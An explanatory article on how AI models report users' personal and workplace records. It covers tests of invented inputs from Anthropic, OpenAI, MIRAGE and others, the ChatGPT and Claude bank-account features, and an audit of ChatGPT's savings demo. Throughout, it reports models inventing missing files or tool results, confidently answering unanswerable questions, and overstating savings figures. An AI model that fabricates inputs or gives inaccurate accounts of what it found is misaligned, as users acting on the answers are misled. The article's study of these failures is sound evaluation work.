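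The version of the mailboxes that EnronQA uses also lacks attachments, according to the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015). Another release, *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST*, keeps 453,832 attachments alongside about 1.2 million messages. The question about the email that Dasovich forwarded can include the attached document's file name, but no EnronQA question can depend on the document's contents. Contracts, invoices and receipts often arrive as attachments, so EnronQA leaves out many of the records that people are most likely to ask about.

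Finally, the mailbox owners were mostly senior managers at one company, writing more than twenty years ago, and they did not write the questions or check the answers. A model wrote each question from the text of the email, whereas real users often remember only vaguely what they want. An owner can also spot errors that no answer key covers, as Kevin Roose did when Bard quoted an email he knew he had never written.

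## Missing files and failed tools: tests of invented input

EnronQA has no questions about missing records. Researchers can fill that gap by asking about a file they haven't provided, or by asking for a search the model can't run. A model that answers anyway must invent the input as well as the answer, which is input hallucination.

### Anthropic's two sets of 500 prompts

Anthropic tests for this before releasing a model and publishes results in a system card that accompanies the release. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set needs a tool that the model lacks, such as a database query. The other refers to missing text, either a file that nobody attached or a placeholder that software failed to fill. For example, a company's program might ask for a summary of an email but send the words "EMAIL TEXT" instead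 of the message.

In the dentist example, a user might ask the model to total the payments in an attached statement when nothing is attached. The model should reply that no file came through. If it replies "$285", it has invented a statement, even though the figure happens to be right.

The score is the share of prompts for which the model did not invent anything, so higher is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.0% on the tool prompts, making up a tool or a result on about 370 of the 500. Mythos Preview scored 84.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 89.5%. On the missing-text prompts, Mythos Preview scored 93.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 91.8%, a gap of ten prompts that could easily be chance.

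The jump from 26.0% to 84.8% is too large to be chance. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes reducing hallucinations as a core training objective for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic probably trained against this fault directly. If so, the new prompts may resemble the training examples, and the improvement could be smaller in situations that look different.

Something is missing from every test prompt, so these scores don't measure how often an ordinary user will see invented input. If one request in 200 needs a missing tool and the model invents a result for 10.5% of those, a user would see an invented result about once in 1,900 requests. A user whose bank connection has just expired would see one far more often.

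Later cards make it hard to extend the series. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, has a section on missing context but no heading for missing tools. The contents list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, includes neither. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, doesn't list them either, but it reports that an automated audit found the model less likely to invent inputs than previous models. That is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model still fails 8% of the time or 1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November.

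### Questions about deleted charts

OpenAI reported a similar test when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It deleted the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI reports failure rates, while Anthropic reports success rates. When Anthropic's figure is converted to a failure rate, Opus 4.7 invented something on 8.2% of missing-text prompts, which is close to GPT-5's 9%. The two tests use different prompts, so we can't tell from them which model is more reliable, but they show that both companies' newer models usually notice when an input is missing altogether.

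### MIRAGE: evidence from earlier in a conversation

Often the user did share the file, but the conversation has since moved on. *MIRAGE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could still tell what such material did and didn't contain.

The researchers put six charts and screenshots at the start of a conversation, and the agent also stored them as files. They then lengthened the conversation with unrelated messages and asked the same 200 questions at four points. The first three were at about 23,000, 50,000 and 80,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The fourth was after the software had *compacted* the conversation, replacing older parts with a summary to save space.

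Of the 200 questions, 100 had answers in the material. Each of the others resembled an answerable question in subject and format but had no answer there. The model had to say whether each question was answerable, name the source and give the answer. Each question went to a fresh copy of the conversation, so the model could not pick up clues from earlier questions.

The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model treated as answerable or tried to answer.

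| Model | 23,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.7 | 25.0 | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6 | 39.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27.3 | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.5 | 82.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 42.0 | 20.0 | 28.3 |
| InternVL3.5-20B | 98.9 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 |

Even GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions in the longest uncompacted conversation. Gemma hardly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It was right about whether an answer existed 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for calling every question answerable.

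Compaction did less damage than one might expect. GPT-5 gave slightly fewer false answers afterwards. The share of answerable questions that Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly from the right source rose from 1.0% to 34.4%; the summary may have brought some of the old material back to the model's attention. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same share fell from 41% to 36%.

A correct answer does not prove that the model found the evidence. At 23,000 tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly gave the username in a fitness profile as "leelin" and named the right file. At 80,000 tokens, it gave the same username but named no source.

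The test has some limits. All 200 questions concern the same six items, so a model that misreads one chart can fail many questions at once. The models were at least a year old by late 2026. The required reply format also reminded the model each time that a question might have no answer. Ordinary users don't give this reminder, so the models might invent more answers in everyday use.

### When the model has to search first

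A natural remedy is to make the model look up the original item before it answers. Liu and colleagues tried this with the five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but only the three Qwen models made working tool calls.

At 80,000 tokens, the extra step helped all three with the answerable questions. Qwen3-VL-30B's share of correct answers from the right source rose by 14 percentage points, to 55%. But its rate of false answers to unanswerable questions rose from 20% to 96%. Searching almost always turns up something related to the question, which probably led the model to respond as if the answer were there.

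Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions have no answer. If *u* is the share of questions that are unanswerable, the search step adds 14 × (1 − *u*) good answers and 76 × *u* false ones per 100 questions. These amounts are equal when *u* is about 16%, so if a false answer does as much harm as a good answer does good, the step helps this model only when *u* is below that level. For bank records or contracts, a false answer may well do more harm than a good answer does good, which would lower the threshold.

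After compaction, the search step lowered all three models' scores on the answerable questions by 8 to 26 points. In one example, Qwen3-VL-30B had to find a GDP figure in a chart. At 80,000 tokens, the lookup returned the chart and the model gave the right figure, 516.40. After compaction, the same lookup returned nothing, and the model reported no answer. The test counts this as a failure because the conversation had once contained the figure, but reporting no answer was the right response to an empty result.

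### Five unanswerable questions about one report

In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) compared seven ways of searching a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers for all seven. Five of the 51 questions had no answer in the report. Some of these rested on a false premise, for example by asking for an interest rate from a statement that gives only amounts of interest.

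The results for four of the systems were as follows.

| Search method | Unanswerable questions answered (of 5) | Answerable questions declined (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 4 | 11 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 2 | 7 |
| Agent with embedding search | 0 | 8 |
| Agent with literal text search | 0 | 0 |

Five questions are far too few to rank the systems, as Tamang and colleagues acknowledge. A system that invented answers 45% of the time would still pass all five about once in 20 attempts.

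Results on the larger set of answerable questions give a reason to distrust one of the two perfect scores. The agent with embedding search was reluctant to answer and never answered an unanswerable question, but the answers it did give were often unreliable. Twenty-one of them contained figures that were not in the text it had retrieved, more than for any other system.

The system using plain embedding search declined 11 questions that the report answers and answered four that it doesn't. Poor search could cause both errors. The model may decline an answerable question because it never receives the right table, or answer an unanswerable one because it receives a similar table. Instructing the model to be more careful would reduce the false answers but would probably also increase the refusals.

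### Absent, empty and cut short

These tests cover different situations, and the model has more to go on in some than in others.

| What went wrong | What the model sees | Coverage in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or tool is absent | A request for something that isn't there | Anthropic's prompts and OpenAI's deleted charts |
| The search returns nothing | A finished search with no results | Only incidentally, in MIRAGE |
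| The record is silently cut short | What looks like a complete record | Partly, in MIRAGE and *Beyond Top-K* |

A missing file is the easiest of the three to notice, because the request mentions an attachment and the model has received none. Anthropic's and OpenAI's highest scores therefore come from the easiest case. Their prompts also don't cover a tool that fails halfway, such as a bank connection that times out after the assistant has started its search.

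An empty result is harder to interpret because a badly worded search or a connection that failed without an error message looks the same as a missing record. None of the four tests was designed to measure how often models wrongly report that a record doesn't exist after getting an empty result.

A search can also return real records that don't include the right one. This happened in the mailbox tests, where gpt-5.6-terra showed no doubt in 74.3% of its wrong answers after a failed search. The unanswerable questions in MIRAGE and *Beyond Top-K* are similar, because the model has plenty of related material but none of it contains the answer.

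When a record is silently shortened, the model may have no clue that anything is missing. This could have happened to the Claude agent that saw only the oldest messages in a thread of 28. The Gujarat report is a more systematic example. Its tables give amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) or crore (10 million rupees), and the heading that states the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. When Tamang and colleagues cut the report into passages of 800 characters, 67.4% of the passages containing figures had lost the unit. A model that guesses the wrong unit misstates the amount by a factor of 100.

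Better training can't fully solve this problem, because a shortened passage may look exactly like a complete one. The software that shortens the passage has to keep the needed information or mark the gap. Tamang and colleagues copied the headings into each passage. For 2,000-character passages, this reduced the share without a unit from 18.0% to 0.3%, but 28.9% of the passages with figures still did not show which financial year they covered.

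### Why models answer anyway

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Training that uses the same scoring will teach a model to guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining earns zero. A model that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, so answering scores better than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine.

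Anthropic's recent cards show that the choice of score can affect which model looks better. When Fable 5.1 answers factual questions from memory, it abstains less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A test that counts only right answers would rank Fable 5.1 higher. On Anthropic's net accuracy score, it comes out slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. Similarly, Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes slightly more false factual claims, and Anthropic found a "surprising number" of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

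Scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers explains guesses about public facts better than it explains invented bank statements. A model has a fair chance of guessing the year of a battle but almost no chance of guessing the total of a missing statement, so even a test with no penalty would rarely reward guessing the total.

Two other explanations seem more likely for private records. One is that the grader can't tell that the answer is wrong. Companies train models partly on people's or other models' judgements of which reply is better. If the grader doesn't have the file either, they may rate "You spent $285 at the dentist" above "I can't see an attachment" because it looks more complete and helpful.

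The other is habit. In most training examples that mention an attached document, the document is probably there, because examples without one are little use for teaching a model to summarise or extract. The model then gets far more practice at answering such requests than at checking that the file arrived. This would fit the quick improvement in Anthropic's scores, since developers can easily create examples with missing files by deleting the files from examples they already have. Silent shortening would be harder to train against, because the developer would also have to give the model a way to tell that text is missing.

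### The cost of refusing

A model that replied "I don't have that file" to every request would score 100% on both of Anthropic's sets of prompts, even though it would be useless. A fair test also needs matching prompts in which the file is present, so that needless refusals lower the model's score.

MIRAGE has such pairs, and they change how some of its results look. Qwen3-VL-30B's false answers fall from 42% to 20% as the conversation gets longer, but its other scores imply that it also rejected about half of the answerable questions at 80,000 tokens, compared with perhaps 15% at the start. It had lost track of the evidence and was rejecting more questions of both kinds, rather than becoming more careful. At the same point, GPT-5 rejected only about 7% of the answerable questions, although it gave false answers to slightly more of the unanswerable ones than Qwen3-VL-30B did.

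The better of the two depends on the user's task. Someone trying to recall a restaurant's name would probably choose GPT-5, because a wrong name is easy to spot and does little harm. Someone checking whether they have already paid a tax bill might prefer more refusals, because a false "yes" could lead to a fine, whereas after a refusal they only have to open the bank's own app.

The wording of a refusal also affects how easily the user can fix the problem. A user can act on "No statement came through, please attach it again" in a few seconds. "I couldn't find any payments" is much less useful, because the user can't tell whether to reconnect the account, try another search or conclude that they never paid.

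## ChatGPT and connected bank accounts

Bank records should be easier for an assistant to report than email. Each transaction has an amount, a date and usually a payee in separate fields, so the model doesn't have to find a payment in a paragraph. But people mostly want totals and judgements from their bank data, and EnronQA leaves out questions of that kind.

OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to bank accounts on 15 May 2026 through a feature called Finances, which was at first a preview for US subscribers to the Pro plan. According to OpenAI's launch post, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and other money matters. By 25 June, OpenAI had extended Finances to Plus subscribers and Android phones. According to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI added credit scores on 21 September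 and extended Finances to the Free and Go plans on 2 October.

### What ChatGPT can see and do

The user signs in to their bank through Plaid and chooses which accounts to share. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. It copies the data and sorts the transactions into categories. OpenAI says this usually takes a few minutes, and in rare cases several hours. After that the data syncs automatically. A dashboard shows spending by category, subscriptions, upcoming bills and net worth.

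Much of what the dashboard shows is inferred from the bank's records. A bank records that $64 went to Target, but not whether it bought groceries or a lamp, so software has to infer the category. It also has to infer which charges are subscriptions and when the next one will come. An assistant can therefore read every transaction correctly and still report the wrong total for groceries. Users can ask ChatGPT which transactions it counted, move any that are in the wrong category and have it remember the correction.

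ChatGPT's Finances feature cannot move money, pay bills or make trades, but that limit does not apply to the rest of ChatGPT. Since August, its browser has been able to act on some websites where the user has signed in, though OpenAI says it asks for confirmation before a payment. On 13 November, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reported a Wallet feature that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases. A user who gets a wrong balance from ChatGPT can now act on it without leaving the app.

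Anthropic launched a similar feature for Claude on 5 November. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a beta for US subscribers that also connects through Plaid, cannot move money and analyses up to two years of transactions. Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet. Because ChatGPT and Claude both use Plaid, delays and gaps in Plaid's data can affect either, however good the model is.

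### Balances

"How much is in my checking account?" is the simplest question a user can ask, because answering it requires no adding up. The main risk is that the balance is out of date. Plaid lets an app request the current balance from the bank or read the balance Plaid stored when it last fetched transactions. OpenAI's help page says that accounts sync automatically and that users can see the time of the last sync, which suggests that ChatGPT normally uses the stored balance.

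Suppose an account holds $900 at the morning sync and a $700 rent payment leaves two hours later. At noon, ChatGPT still reports $900. That matches the data it has, but a user who relies on it to spend $300 will overdraw the account. When ChatGPT's bank link launched, Plaid said that it enabled "real-time answers", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts*. An app can provide real-time answers if it makes a live request each time, but the phrase overstates how current stored data is.

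A broken connection can make the balance much older. Something as ordinary as a changed password or new bank terms that the customer has to accept can break it. Plaid then stops refreshing the balance until the connection is repaired, which usually requires the user to sign in again. Meanwhile, Finances may keep showing data from the last successful sync. The dashboard flags accounts that need attention, but users who ask about their money in an ordinary chat may never see the flag unless ChatGPT mentions it.

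Since September, users have also been able to link their credit report from Experian, a credit bureau. The report updates monthly and gives the balance that the lender last reported, so ChatGPT can have two different balances for the same credit card. If a user paid off $2,000 last week, the bank connection might show zero while the credit report still shows $2,000. Neither record is faulty, but a user who asks "How much do I owe?" needs the balance from the bank connection.

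### Totals by category

To answer a question such as "How much did I spend on eating out last month?", ChatGPT has to count the right transactions. OpenAI warns that a spending breakdown may look wrong if it counts transfers, credit card payments, reimbursements or duplicate pending charges as spending.

No simple rule for counting card payments always gives the right spending total. A user might buy $400 of goods on a credit card and later pay the card bill from a checking account. If both accounts are linked, ChatGPT has records of $400 in purchases and a $400 payment. It should ignore the payment, because counting both would double the spending to $800. But if the user linked only the checking account, the payment is the only record of those purchases, and ignoring it would reduce the total to zero.

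Reimbursements are harder still, because it may be unclear what the user wants to know. For example, a user pays $200 for a restaurant meal and three friends each send back $50. The bank shows a restaurant charge and three incoming payments, possibly with nothing to connect them. The user's restaurant spending could reasonably be counted as $200, the full charge, or $50, the amount left after the repayments. ChatGPT could give either figure, as long as it explained how it had treated the repayments.

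Pending charges can make recent totals too high or too low. A restaurant charge might be $80 while pending and $96 once it posts with the tip. Some banks, including Capital One and USAA, don't send Plaid pending transactions, so purchases appear only once they post, usually within days but occasionally after up to two weeks. If a customer of one of those banks asks on Friday whether they are within their grocery budget, the answer may leave out most of that week's purchases.

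The change from pending to posted can also create duplicates. Plaid deletes the pending transaction and adds a posted one with a new identifier, and the two changes may arrive on separate pages of the same update. An app that added the new entry before processing the deletion would briefly count the restaurant charge twice, for a total of $176 ($80 + $96). This may be one source of the duplicates that OpenAI warns about. At least in Plaid's older interface, the posted entry also carries the posting date instead of the purchase date, so a meal on 30 April can end up in May's total.

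Even when the data is complete and current, a payment may be in the wrong category. A supermarket payment can cover food, clothes and a television, but the bank records only the total. If the software files every Target payment under shopping, someone who buys most of their food there could get a grocery total that is far too low.

In *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*, a TechRadar reviewer with real accounts connected asked for the year's spending on eating out and received a breakdown by restaurant. ChatGPT pointed out a recent rise, and the reviewer recognised several spikes as birthdays and family celebrations. This is some evidence that ChatGPT had the right kind of transactions on roughly the right dates. It is much weaker evidence that the total was correct, and the review does not compare the total with any statements. The same spikes would still appear if one card were missing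 or ChatGPT had counted a few deliveries twice.

### Subscriptions and bill payments

Software finds a user's subscriptions by looking for repeated charges. In the TechRadar test, ChatGPT wrote that the subscriptions it had found appeared consistently each month. Monthly charges are a good sign of a streaming service, but annual subscriptions, which people are probably most likely to forget, don't show that pattern.

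Annual subscriptions are easy to miss in a short transaction history. Plaid's default 90-day history has about a one in four chance of including a given annual charge, and a single payment shows no pattern. It takes more than a year of history to include the charge twice, so Claude's two-year limit should usually be enough where the bank supplies that much. A longer history also brings in subscriptions that the user has since cancelled, but wrongly listing one of those wastes only a minute, while overlooking an annual plan can cost the user another year's fee.

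One record can answer "Did I pay the electricity bill?", as with an EnronQA question, but here the right answer may be no. ChatGPT can wrongly say no if the payment came from an unlinked account, was made after the last sync or appears under an unfamiliar company name. A user who believes this might pay twice. ChatGPT could also wrongly say yes by mistaking last month's payment for this month's or by relying on a pending payment that never posts.

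The most useful answer gives details the user can check, such as "A $92 payment to the electricity company on 3 December is still pending", rather than just "Yes, it's paid."

One of OpenAI's suggested questions is "Do I have any duplicate payments?" This is hard to answer reliably because the bank data may itself contain duplicates. A leftover pending entry can look like a second charge, and a user who trusts the answer may dispute a legitimate payment.

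### What the user can afford

Whether someone can afford a $3,000 holiday depends on their balance, usual spending and upcoming bills, so every error described so far can affect the answer. If ChatGPT misses a $700 rent payment and a $300 insurance renewal, it will overestimate the user's spare money by $1,000. Mistakes can also cancel out, as with the dentist's bill, so a correct answer doesn't show that ChatGPT read the records correctly.

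Whether a user can afford something also depends on facts that no bank has. ChatGPT can store these as "financial memories". OpenAI's examples include a debt to the user's parents and an arrangement to split the rent with a partner. Like bank data, these memories can go out of date. If the user repays their parents in cash, the connected accounts won't show the repayment, and ChatGPT may keep counting the debt until the user corrects it.

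Even with perfect information, people disagree about how much money to keep in reserve, so there may be no single correct answer to compare with ChatGPT's. The figures and arithmetic it uses can still be checked.

### The savings plan in OpenAI's launch post

OpenAI's launch post contains enough figures for such a check. It shows ChatGPT helping a user save a little more over the next few months, first without account data and then with it. In the second version, ChatGPT listed the user's spending from 1 February to 9 May, proposed limits and estimated how much each would save.

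ChatGPT reported about $1,620 of dining spending over 98 days and proposed a cap of $450 a month, with an expected saving of $150 to $250 a month. The user was spending about $503 in an average month (1,620 ÷ 98 × 30.42), so the cap would save about $53. Even if the user spent nothing on dining in the first nine days of May, and the whole $1,620 was spent in the previous three months, the average would be $540 a month and the saving $90.

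The table repeats the calculation for the other categories. It converts ChatGPT's weekly grocery target of $125 to $150 into a monthly one.

| Category | Spent in 98 days | Monthly average | Proposed monthly limit | Saving implied by the average | Saving if all spending was before May | Saving ChatGPT stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $90 | $150–250 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $117 | $150–250 |
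| Transport | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $83 | $100–200 |
| Groceries | $2,150 | $667 | $543–652 | $16–124 | $65–174 | $100–150 |

ChatGPT's savings estimates for dining, shopping and transport are all too high, even if the user spent nothing in May. The grocery estimate is more reasonable. The user was spending about $154 a week, so a target of $150 would save very little, but the strict target of $125 would save about as much as ChatGPT expected.

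The saving on transport may be below $50. ChatGPT excluded required repairs from its $400 target, but the $1,450 in transport spending seems to include car maintenance. If $150 of that was for a repair, the user's other transport spending already averaged about $403 a month, so meeting the target would save almost nothing.

ChatGPT then added up one figure from each category: $200 for dining, $200 for shopping, $150 for transport, $125 for groceries and $30 for cancelling a subscription or two. These do add up to the stated total of about $705 a month. The savings implied by the averages, plus the same $30 for subscriptions, come to roughly $240 to $345, depending on the grocery target. If all the spending fell before May, the total is $385 to $495. Even the lowest savings ChatGPT stated for each category add up to $520.

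The difference matters because ChatGPT advised the user to start an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings. If their spending falls by only $240 to $345, they need another $155 to $260 a month from elsewhere. They may well have it, since a salary of $110,000 is about $9,170 a month before tax and the five categories in the plan account for only about $2,140. But the plan doesn't show their tax, housing costs or existing savings, so a reader can't tell whether the transfer is affordable.

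Part of the gap could come from a recent month of unusually high spending. If the user spent $650 on dining in April, a $450 cap would save $200 compared with that month. The rest of the period would then average about $434 a month, which is already under the cap. This would explain the whole $705 only if April's spending across the four categories was about 30% to 40% higher than in the rest of the period. That is possible, and ChatGPT may have had monthly figures it did not display. However, it told the user it was relying mostly on February to April as a whole, plus early May, and it gave no sign that its savings were relative to one expensive month.

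This is a single demonstration, perhaps with invented accounts, so it cannot show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes for real users. The category totals could all be correct, and the final addition is correct. The error is probably in ChatGPT's estimated savings, which don't follow from the spending and the caps. It is easy to overlook because the answer puts a 98-day total near a one-month limit. A reader who sees $1,620 and then $450 may assume that the cap is a large cut. A program could catch the mismatch by recalculating each saving, but only if it knew which figures belonged together.

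Without account data, ChatGPT gave general tips and estimated that a light effort could often save "an extra few hundred dollars/month". That vague estimate fits the user's figures better than the personalised $705 does. The connected version is more useful in other ways because it identifies where the money went, but its exact figures could make the user too confident in the savings.

### What OpenAI's benchmark measures

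OpenAI's main published evidence of quality is an internal benchmark it created with more than 50 finance professionals. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for Finances at launch, scored 79 out of 100. GPT-5.5 Pro, available to Pro subscribers, scored 82.5.

A score of 79 is a weighted composite of accuracy and of response quality as graded by experts, so it does not mean that 79% of the answers were right. OpenAI does not give the weights or the separate scores. If the two parts counted equally, a model could reach 79 with 90 for quality and 68 for accuracy, or the reverse, and the difference would matter a great deal to someone asking whether they had paid a bill.

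Even a separate accuracy score would combine several kinds of mistake, such as getting a tax rule wrong, miscalculating a loan or misreading a transaction. The benchmark doesn't include a rate for misreported records, and the launch post doesn't make clear how many of the benchmark's tasks, if any, involved connected accounts.

The scores may also be out of date. On 7 October, OpenAI began moving ordinary chats to GPT-6, with GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for the Free and Go plans. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't give a new personal finance score or say whether Finances changed models as well. If it did, people on free accounts may now be getting answers from a model that neither published score covers.

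Such scores can easily mislead. *ChatGPT Just Launched Personal Finance Features, But…They're Already Late*, from Origin, a rival company that sells an AI financial adviser, compares ChatGPT's 82.5 with the 98.3% Origin scored on a sample exam for financial planners. The two figures come from different tests with different scoring, and passing an exam for planners doesn't show that an assistant can tell a card payment from a purchase.

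### Tests of related skills

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that 17 current models averaged 43% accuracy in a September test by the British firm Saturn. The test's 121 questions were about general money matters, not users' own accounts.

*BankMathBench* (2026) tests the calculations behind everyday banking products such as deposits, savings accounts and loans. The easier questions cover a single product, while the harder ones compare several or add conditions. Training models to write the right formula and let a software tool do the arithmetic substantially improved their results. For a dining total, the formula is trivial, and the hard part is deciding which transactions to include.

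*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Edinburgh, deals more directly with the problem of finding the right data. Milsom gave an AI agent 12 kinds of office task in a simulated wealth-management firm with invented client data. The tasks included calculating a client's net worth and preparing year-end summaries from ledgers. To check the results, software recalculated the numbers and looked for the finished file in the right place.

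Finding files and delivering the output limited the agent more than arithmetic did. Each task came in two versions, and the agent generally did better with the one that specified more exactly what to produce and where to put it. These results fit the mailbox tests, where most of the wrong answers followed a failed search. But Milsom tested mainly one agent setup on a small set of tidy data. A consumer's bank feed has unfamiliar payee names and missing accounts, and the user may ask only "Where does my money go?"

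Milsom's way of checking answers would suit a test of bank assistants. Researchers could invent a year of transactions for each of several households and calculate the correct totals from the full list. They could then give the assistant a flawed copy with, for example, a duplicate pending charge in one account and another account missing. Because they would know what they had changed, they could tell whether a wrong total came from missing data or from the model's handling of what it received.

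They would also need to report results separately for each type of question, since an assistant that reports balances accurately could still be poor at finding annual subscriptions. The test would not need to be huge. If an assistant answered 300 independent questions of one type without a mistake, its error rate on similar questions would probably be below 1%. A few dozen questions, more than most reviewers try, would be too few to rule out an error rate of 5%, even if the assistant answered them all correctly.

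## Workplace assistants: email, documents and company data

Each payment in a bank account normally has one record and one owner, whereas many people write and revise workplace records, and perhaps nobody has permission to read them all. Employees also ask assistants about material they have never seen, so they may be less able than Kevin Roose was to spot an invented email.

### One question, several budgets

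Suppose an employee asks what budget their company agreed for an office move. A March email proposes £40,000, and April minutes record a cut to £35,000. In May the finance team raises the figure to £38,000 in a spreadsheet that only managers can open.

An assistant that finds only the email will report the out-of-date figure of £40,000. If it also finds the minutes, it has to work out that they replaced the proposal. The dates help, but the newest document isn't always the most reliable. For example, someone might copy the old £40,000 into a slide in June.

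The spreadsheet causes a different problem. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, retrieves only documents that the user could normally open, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a report on a UK government-wide trial. It could therefore tell the employee £35,000 and a manager £38,000, and both answers would be faithful to the documents it retrieved. The employee probably wants the company's actual budget, so £35,000 is wrong for their purpose, but better search would not fix this. The assistant may not be allowed to mention the spreadsheet, since even the existence of some files, such as a redundancy plan, is confidential. It can still say that the figure comes from the April minutes and that the user may not have access to later decisions.

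Permissions can also be too loose. In an Australian government trial in 2024, Copilot showed some staff sensitive documents they should not have been able to open, because colleagues had not classified or stored them properly. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* quotes an official who blamed their agency's file management, not Copilot. Tightening permissions prevents such leaks, but it may leave more employees with answers like the £35,000 one.

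Organisations have their own vocabulary. "Falcon" might be a project in one department and a meeting room in another, and a model can't learn that from public text. If an assistant matches words without knowing what they mean, it can retrieve the wrong documents. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports one user's complaint that Copilot returned irrelevant documents because they contained a single word from the question.

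Other answers are spread over several systems. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who emails about a bug, a support agent who mentions it in a Teams chat and a developer who opens a ticket. The systems don't link the three items, so an assistant has to recognise that they concern the same bug. Copilot also needs a plugin or connector to reach data outside Microsoft 365. Without one for the ticket system, it could read the email and the chat but not the ticket, and might report that nobody had acted.

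### WinSyn: a simulated company with known answers

EnronQA uses a real company's mail. In work at Microsoft Research, Sutradhar and colleagues instead simulated company projects, writing the answers before the emails. If a model had written hundreds of emails first, someone would have had to work out the right answers from them and could have made the same mistakes as the assistants under test.

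The software starts with a short document, such as a company newsletter. A language model expands it into a staff list, large pieces of work, smaller tasks and a daily diary for each task. The model writes questions and answers from the diaries, then writes the emails, which can add detail but must not change any answer. The assistants are given only the emails. Programs and language models check every stage for errors, such as a description that mentions events from later in the project.

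The result is four projects with 601 emails and 100 questions in total. Each project lasts 100 to 117 days and involves 22 to 25 employees. The questions range from who worked on a task to a full status report. Sutradhar and colleagues tested two search agents, both using gpt-5.4. One, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and searching. The other, an adapted version of the Onyx research agent, first divides the question into parts.

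The same model, gpt-5.4, graded the answers from 0 to 1. Completeness is the share of the reference answer's key information that the agent included, and faithfulness is how well the retrieved emails support what it wrote.

| Project | Completeness, ReAct | Completeness, Onyx | Faithfulness, ReAct | Faithfulness, Onyx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe billing | 0.607 | 0.431 | 0.928 | 0.912 |
| VS Code | 0.517 | 0.414 | 0.909 | 0.892 |
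| Cloud platform | 0.672 | 0.450 | 0.898 | 0.879 |
| Data platform | 0.640 | 0.452 | 0.933 | 0.915 |

The agents found support for most of what they wrote, but they left out between a third and three-fifths of the key information. The $200 dental total is also incomplete. Some omissions may not matter, because a reference answer can include more than a user needs.

Sutradhar and colleagues also scored "soundness", which falls when an answer contradicts the reference. It ranged from 0.747 to 0.883 and was lower than faithfulness for both agents on all four projects. This suggests that some statements matched the retrieved emails but not the truth. An agent would make this error if it relied on an email about a decision the team later reversed, although the published scores don't show how often that was the cause.

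Long answers such as status reports were less complete than short ones. ReAct scored 0.496 for completeness on long answers and 0.665 on short ones. Onyx's scores by answer length are hard to trust because they conflict with its scores by project. Its relevance score is at least 0.706 on every project but at most 0.680 for both long and short answers, which is impossible if both breakdowns cover the same questions.

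WinSyn's simulated mailboxes hold at most 181 emails each, so a real company's mail would probably be harder to search. They also lack company jargon and mail from outsiders. Every question has an answer, so WinSyn, like EnronQA, can't show whether an assistant abstains when it should.

### Documents that disagree or lack the answer

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle poor search results. The researchers, from China Mobile, took 491 real questions from the logs of working RAG systems in areas such as energy, law and finance, and paired them with flawed search results to make 983 test cases. In 447 cases the results included irrelevant documents on similar topics, in 227 the documents did not contain enough to answer the question, and in 309 they contradicted each other. All 13 models were given the documents directly, so a wrong answer could not come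 from a model's own failed search.

When the documents lacked the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but it declined to answer in only 42.7% of cases. Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6%. When the documents disagreed, DeepSeek-R1 recognised the conflict most often, in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 least often, in 18.5%. In the office example, a model that missed the conflict would report one budget, right or wrong, as if no other figure existed, and the user would have no reason to check it.

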